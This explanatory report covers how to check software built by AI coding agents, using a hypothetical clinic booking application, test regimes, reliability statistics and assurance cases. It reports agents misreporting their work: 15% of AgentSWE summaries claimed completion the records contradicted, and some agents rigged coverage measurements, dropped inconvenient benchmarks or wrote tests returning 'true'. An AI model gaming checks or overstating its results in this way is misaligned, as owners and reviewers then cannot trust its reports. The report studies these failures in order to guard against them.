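| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5's code, not the reverse. Their results support the more general rule that a reviewer should be at least as capable as the author. GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's programs worse, even though they came from a different model. Having Claude review GPT-5.5's programs cost about twice as much as having Claude write the programs alone, and the final programs were no better than Claude's own.

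Because the reviewer could rewrite the whole program, the experiment doesn't separate finding faults from solving the problem again. Contest problems are also short and precisely stated, unlike a clinic's requirements. A reviewer that can run the programs might break fewer correct ones.

Starting the review in a new session probably helps, whichever model does it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites research in which models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own answers in the same conversation without outside feedback. For the clinic's refund code, the new reviewer should get the manager's original rule rather than the agent's interpretation of it.

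### Can an owner trust the agent's final report?

When an agent finishes, it usually writes a summary of what it built and tested. An owner who never reads the code may have little else to go on. In AgentSWE, the study in which coding agents had to build other AI agents, Wang and colleagues compared these summaries with the agents' own records. Nine of the 61 summaries (15%) said work was complete when the records showed otherwise. These were 6 of the 42 on products built from scratch and 3 of the 19 on attempts to improve an existing agent's score. The records never contradicted a summary that admitted partial failure.

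So a report of failure deserves more trust than a report of success. But a product can still be bad when the report on it matches the agent's records. The 50 products built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on hidden cases, even though most of the reports didn't contradict the records.

The software that an agent delivers can also misreport what it has done. One product was supposed to produce documentation in five categories, but on every hidden case it left four empty and reported the run as complete. The clinic's application could similarly display "Refund sent" without checking that the payment service had accepted the request. A reviewer can look for such messages and check what the program verifies before displaying them.

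### Why a repair needs its own check

A single successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists. Showing that a repair works takes much more evidence, because someone has to establish that no similar attack succeeds and that the application still does everything it should. An agent that is good at finding faults may still be bad at repairing them.

The security software company 1Password tested this in 2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet describe asking GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google Chrome and Linux. They chose vulnerabilities whose official repairs had needed changes in several places. They also varied the instructions, sometimes deliberately giving the wrong cause or suggesting the wrong repair.

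The models made 6,480 attempts, and the researchers excluded 400 in which a model appeared to have looked up the official repair. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the rest:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 repairs |
|---|---|
| Closed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Closed it but wrongly changed how the application behaves | 20.1% |
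| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

With correct guidance, the share of clean repairs rose only to 31%, and with incorrect guidance it fell to 15%. The models often closed only some of the routes to a vulnerability. Some repairs rejected valid requests along with malicious ones.

More than a third of the repairs that closed the vulnerability were fragile. In one case, an application passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. The models often filtered out particular characters, which stopped the known attack but might not stop a differently worded one. The right repair was to replace the component with a restricted version that couldn't run dangerous commands.

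These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the two models also graded the repairs. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile post on the blog flyingpenguin, points to figures later in the paper. The automated grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux vulnerability, 248 repairs contained a small bug that was also in the maintainers' first official repair, which the graders used as their model answer. The graders detected the bug in only 24 of them.

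The blog is right that the paper's headline figures needed a clearer warning, but its accusation of disinformation goes too far, since the researchers published the damaging figures themselves. The known errors mostly made the models look better than they were, so they are no reason to think the repairs were better than reported. The study did not compare the models with human developers on the same tasks, and the Linux maintainers' own first attempt had the same bug. 1Password acknowledges criticism that its restrictions on the models may have limited their results. The study is therefore good evidence that a plausible repair can be wrong, but weak evidence of how often agents' repairs are wrong.

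An agent may not fix a problem even when told exactly what is wrong. In eight of ten AgentSWE runs that involved adding features to existing products, DeepSeek-V4-Pro received feedback during development naming a requirement that the finished product still violated.

When Anthropic used Claude to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, its own researchers confirmed each initial finding and wrote the fixes by hand. In its comments on the 1Password study, Anthropic recommended checking fixes by running them, not just reading them, and leaving the final review to experts.

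Suppose a reviewer finds that the clinic's old web address returns other patients' records, and the agent adds an ownership check. Someone should repeat the original request to confirm that it now fails, and try it at every other address that returns records. They should also log in as a clinician and open a patient's record, because a check that allows only the patient would stop the attack but also lock out clinicians.

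## Which combination of checks would catch subtle failures?

Every method so far either misses at least one of the clinic's five faults or finds it only if somebody thought to look in the right place. A combination should do better, as long as the checks don't all depend on one person's reading of the rules. The eight-step regime below assumes the manager can pay a developer for a week or two but can't read code herself.

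### From the first conversation to the first month of use

Before the agent writes anything, the developer asks the manager about particular cases. Should a patient who cancels a 09:00 Tuesday appointment on Monday evening get her money back? May a father see his six-year-old's appointments? What happens if the clinician cancels? The developer adds the answers to the specification as worked examples. An hour of these questions probably takes less effort than any other check, and it can reveal a rule that the manager stated badly, which testing the application against that rule cannot do.

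Some of these cases become acceptance scenarios, each describing a short sequence of events and its expected outcome. The clinic uses them to decide whether to accept the application. The agent gets half of the scenarios. The developer keeps the rest, mostly ones that combine features, on a machine the agent can't access. If she has to reveal one of these, she replaces it.

Somebody other than the builder, either a person or another company's model, then writes the properties from the specification without seeing the code. Tests check these properties against random sequences of bookings, moves and cancellations, and some tests force two requests to collide. The builder can use these tests too, as long as the developer keeps a second generator for the final judgement.

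In the fourth step, the developer measures the tests with one mutant for each safeguard. The developer also checks every address for safeguards, because a missing safeguard is itself a fault.

Next, the developer tries to misuse the application. She requests records she shouldn't see, using a list of addresses taken from the server's code, and then tests every database table with the key from the browser. She also tries to change the price of an appointment.

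Proof takes a lot of work, so it should be reserved for rules that are short to state and cause serious harm when broken. For the clinic, that means the rule against double booking. A PostgreSQL constraint can provide much of the same benefit with less work by rejecting any appointment whose time range overlaps another for the same clinician. This single constraint covers new bookings, moves and simultaneous requests, whichever part of the server sends them. It must still allow back-to-back appointments, which a test can confirm.

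The clinic then releases the application gradually, perhaps to one clinician's patients for two weeks while the receptionist also keeps the old calendar up to date. A gradual release limits harm more reliably than it reveals faults. If a fault affects one booking in 500, the first 50 bookings have less than a 10% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance takes about 1,500 bookings.

So monitoring has to continue after everyone is using the application. A small separate program can search the calendar for overlaps every night, recalculate each refund from the two times involved, and list anyone who opened a record that wasn't theirs. The developer also needs a tested way to return to the previous version of the code without rolling back the data, because restoring last night's database would erase today's bookings. A rollback can't recover a refund paid by mistake or undo the disclosure of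 a medical record.

### The five faults again

The table gives the likely result of each check. Gradual release and monitoring share a column because both rely on watching real use.

| Fault | Cases agreed with the manager | Withheld scenarios | Separately written properties | Mutants | Attempted misuse | Proof of the scheduling rules | Release and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Back-to-back appointments refused | No: the rule was already clear | Yes: one scenario books adjoining slots | Yes: the simple model accepts the booking | Perhaps: a surviving mutant points to the untested case | No: refusing a booking gives nobody access | Yes, if the rules say which bookings to accept | Perhaps: patients or staff may complain |
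| (b) Moves skip the overlap check | No: the mistake is in the code | Yes: one scenario moves into an occupied slot | Yes: random moves soon clash | Yes, if the developer looks for a check to remove and finds none | Perhaps: a tester might try to take a full slot | Yes: the proof fails for moves | Yes: the nightly search finds the overlap |
| (c) Two requests take one slot | No: the mistake is in the code | No: each scenario has one user at a time | Yes, if the tests force a collision | Perhaps: there is no lock to remove | Perhaps: a tester might send requests together | Only if the proof covers simultaneous requests | Yes: the nightly search finds the overlap |
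| (d) Old address lacks the ownership check | No: the rule was already clear | No: scenarios use the interface | Only if the generator includes the old address | Yes, if the old address is on the list | Yes, if the old address is on the list | No: the rules concern times | Perhaps: the access log shows it, after the leak |
| (e) Refund rule misread | Yes: the Monday evening case settles it | Yes: one scenario cancels 15 hours ahead | Yes, if their author uses the agreed cases | No: the tests fit the wrong boundary | No: the patient does nothing forbidden | No: the rules don't mention refunds | Yes: the recalculated refund differs |

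At least two checks can catch each fault, but the checks are less independent than they look. Properties, mutants and attempted misuse all miss the ownership fault if the developer's list omits the old address. Similarly, if the developer records the manager's answer incorrectly, the scenarios, properties and nightly recalculation all miss the refund fault because they use the same wrong expected result.

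This is why multiplying the checks' miss rates together is misleading. If seven checks each missed 30% of faults independently, only about one fault in 4,600 would escape them all, but that independence is unrealistic. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the equivalent warning about separately written programs that vote. If two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing probably won't reveal the problem.

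The checks in the table were also chosen after the faults were known. A fairer trial would have an outsider plant ten faults in a copy of the application without telling the developer what they were. Finding all ten would be encouraging, but still consistent with missing up to 26% of faults of that kind.

### Removing the agent's freedom to do badly

Regehr, who tested Anthropic's compiler with random programs, makes a general argument for regimes like this one. In his experience, coding agents do good work on tightly constrained tasks and fail in baffling ways on others. If an agent is free to do some part of a job badly, he doesn't trust it to do that part well. He calls each such part a degree of freedom. His remedy is an executable oracle, a program that judges the agent's output automatically. A test is a weak oracle, and a fuzzer is much stronger because it does the work of a vast collection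 of tests. He admits that removing every degree of freedom is an aspiration.

His best example comes from his own field. Before a program runs, compilers such as LLVM try to work out which bits of a number are certain, so they can simplify the code. For each operation, the compiler needs a transfer function, which takes what is known about the inputs and returns what is known about the result. If two numbers are known only to be even, meaning the last bit of each is 0, a good transfer function for addition reports that the last bit of the sum is 0 and the other bits are unknown.

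A transfer function is sound if it never reports a bit as certain when that bit could differ, and precise if it reports as many certain bits as it can. Either property is easy to achieve alone. For addition, a function that reports every bit as unknown is sound but useless, and one that reports every bit of the sum as 0 leaves nothing unknown but is wrong for 2 + 4. An agent that has to satisfy both measures must work out how addition behaves.

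Regehr had OpenAI's Codex write transfer functions and found its unaided work "not bad at this, but not great". He then gave it his group's tools for checking soundness and measuring precision. He judged the new results better than anything he had seen in a real compiler or in his group's earlier work, which used random search, but he published no figures for the comparison. Code length was the only thing he had left unconstrained, and Codex wrote some very large functions. He thinks a cap on size would easily fix that.

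The clinic can also use opposing measures, pairing the misuse tests with tests that log in as each kind of user and open everything that user is entitled to see. Likewise, a speed target needs to be paired with a check that the answers are correct.

Regehr lists four kinds of quality that oracles don't adequately cover:

- Software architecture and ease of maintenance. He describes JustHTML, a program for reading web pages that an agent wrote against a large existing test suite. The agent worked itself into a poor design, and the project's author had to lead it through the reorganisation by hand.
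- Duplication and needless complexity. One agent gave Regehr the code he wanted plus elaborate machinery for coordinating simultaneous tasks, in a setting where only one task ever runs.
- The polish of a graphical interface.
- Security. Fuzzers help a great deal, but they may not notice that a program misuses an encryption library.

He concludes that agents' code is generally unsuitable where qualities like security and maintainability matter. This goes a little too far for security, because developers can automate some security checks. For example, a developer can script a request for another user's record and run it at every address after every change. Such tests miss attacks that nobody has scripted, which is a good reason to keep a person involved.

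The argument has a more awkward gap when the oracle's author misreads the requirements, because the oracle then enforces that mistake. The hour with the manager therefore has to come before anyone writes the oracle.

Regehr advises watching an agent use each tool successfully several times before leaving the agent alone for a long run. Agents stop slow tools too early, and if a tool is missing, they may write a bad replacement. He has also seen them leave out inconvenient benchmarks and rig the measurement of code coverage. The clinic's developer should therefore run the final checks herself, on a machine the agent never controlled.

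### A team that stopped reading its code

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to other companies' systems, has taken automated checking further than most. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes a team that he and two colleagues founded in July 2025. The team's rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that the company doing this builds security infrastructure.

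The team started with ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that just returns "true". It switched to scenarios that describe what a user does from start to finish. It often keeps these outside the project, where the agents can't rewrite them. A language model judges the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user. Willison, a software developer who saw a demonstration, compares the withheld scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside team.

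The team also built working copies of six outside services, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them without hitting the real services' limits. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the copies let the team test failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in a live service. For example, a copy of the clinic's payment service could accept a payment and then stop responding, as many times as the developer wanted.

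This is a first-hand report of how one team works, and there is no particular reason to doubt it, but it doesn't show how well the resulting software works. McCarthy gives no counts of defects, security faults or incidents, no satisfaction scores, and no comparison with code that people reviewed. He also offers no data for his claim that, since late 2024, long runs by agents have begun to "compound correctness rather than error".

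The design has weak points too. Satisfaction is an average, so a score of 99.9% over 1,000 runs could include one run in which a stranger opened a customer's files. The scenarios also steer the agents until their work converges, so the agents can gradually fit their work to the scenarios without ever reading them. Another set of scenarios, kept out of the loop, would show how much this happens. And if the same model writes both the application and the copy of an outside service, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

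Withholding scenarios has good experimental support. Dropping human review has much less, and Regehr's list suggests what a team might lose by it.

### How many hours without a failure?

Suppose the clinic's application has passed every check and the developer wants to quantify its reliability. The rule of three applies to hours as well as to test programs, provided that failures occur at a constant rate. To claim with 95% confidence that the application fails less than once in 10,000 hours, she needs about 30,000 hours (3.4 years) without a failure. If one failure occurs, she needs about 47,000 hours in total.

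She may not have to wait that long. If the clinic's patients send 20 requests an hour, 30,000 hours of use is 600,000 requests, which a computer sending ten a second can finish in about 17 hours. Making those requests realistic is the difficult part. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same program can be reliable for one set of users and unreliable for another. If the simulation never includes a clock change, a full calendar or a confused patient pressing "pay" three times, the resulting reliability figure won't apply to this clinic.

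Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple formula for somebody who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A trial month without a failure therefore gives even odds of another such month, and only a 1 in 13 chance of a full year without one. The developer also has the results of the other checks, which justify more optimism than this. But prior evidence has to be very strong to make much difference. In one of their examples, an observer can test a program for only 1,000 hours. To conclude that it is as likely as not to run for a million hours without failing, she essentially has to believe so before the test begins.

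A builder's good record gives only limited assurance about its next project. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, an observer who initially considered every success rate equally likely would put its chance of succeeding on the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an agent that had built ten excellent booking applications, that chance would be 11/12, or about 92%, if the new application closely resembled the old ones.

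Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time. After 130, it was 1,054, less than four times as long despite nearly twelve times as much testing. Any repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly, the count of failure-free hours should restart after each repair.

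Testing takes too long to show that software is reliable enough for lives to depend on it. Butler and Finelli consider software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until it failed once would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They also extrapolated from how a program improves as developers remove its bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first repair and the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

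Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but they say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the oracle is right. If there is a 10% chance that the clinic's application and its expected answers share a misreading, a billion passing tests can't raise confidence in the application above 90%. Littlewood and Strigini also object to being credited with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

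### Writing the argument down

An assurance case is a written argument that a particular system is good enough for a particular use. It states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Many older standards instead prescribe good practices and assume that a developer who follows them will produce a safe system. In 2011, users of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, still couldn't agree on what following its practices establishes, which Littlewood and Strigini found astonishing.

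Part of the clinic's case might look like this:

| To claim that no patient can read another patient's record, the developer must show that | Evidence |
|---|---|
| her list of addresses is complete | The list from the server's code matches the addresses in a month of access logs |
| every address on it refuses the wrong patient | One request per address as the wrong patient, and one without logging in |
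| the tests would notice a missing check | Each mutant without an ownership check fails at least one test |
| nobody can go around the server | The database rejects every request made with the key in the browser |
| this will stay true | The tests run before each release, and the access log raises an alarm |

Setting this out in a table makes the gaps easier to find. The table doesn't cover backups or a receptionist who shares her password. The first row is also questionable, because an old address that nobody has used for a month doesn't appear in any log, so the evidence for that row depends entirely on how well the developer read the code.

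If the person who wants to release the application also writes the case, they may collect only the evidence that supports it. Somebody with no stake in the release should try to show that each row is false. Littlewood and Strigini would also attach a level of confidence to each claim. They expect good evidence from several sources combined to justify more confidence than any one source, though not dramatically more.

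### How much checking is enough?

An error that occurs once in 10,000 uses will happen about seven times a year in a program that people use 200 times a day. In a personal recipe finder nobody will care, in a shop it means seven apologies and refunds, and in a program that calculates drug doses it could mean seven poisoned patients.

For a personal tool, such as a habit tracker on the owner's laptop, a demo and tests of a few awkward cases are usually enough. The owner should worry less about wrong answers than about what the tool can access. It shouldn't be able to reach files she can't risk losing, and it shouldn't be open to the internet. If she has a backup and nobody else uses the tool, she can find the remaining faults through everyday use.

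A shop that takes payments needs most of these checks. Card details should go straight to an established payment company, so that the shop's code never handles them. The properties should focus on money, for example that every payment matches exactly one order or refund. The misuse tests should try to change prices and open other customers' orders. Thirty thousand realistic simulated orders without an error would be evidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000, and a computer can run them in under an hour. A few hours with a human security tester would probably be worth the expense here, unlike formal proof. A daily comparison of orders with the payment company's records would catch many of the errors that the other checks miss.

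Medical software that recommends a dose or a diagnosis needs the whole regime and an assurance case, and people independent of the builder should examine both. The dose calculation is a good candidate for proof, since it is short and exact. Testing alone won't be enough. To support a claim of fewer than one error in ten million, testers would need 30 million realistic cases. A computer could run them overnight, but somebody would have to supply the correct dose for each. Until there is much better evidence, a clinician or pharmacist should check each recommendation, and if nobody can do that, the hospital shouldn't use the software. The clinic's booking application falls between the shop and the dose calculator, because a double booking is a nuisance but the application's records are as sensitive as a hospital's.

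Sellers in the European Union now also have legal reasons to do this work. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the act has required reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The first report is due within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller one within 72 hours. The act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the act covers apps that users install on their phones but generally not those they reach only through a browser, so the clinic's web application would probably fall outside it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) is broader and covers software however it is supplied, including as an online service. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault for injury, damage to property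 and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover privacy breaches or purely financial losses, although other laws may. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summary, the directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and claimants can ask a court for access to relevant evidence the manufacturer holds. That evidence could include records of what the seller tested before release and what it skipped.
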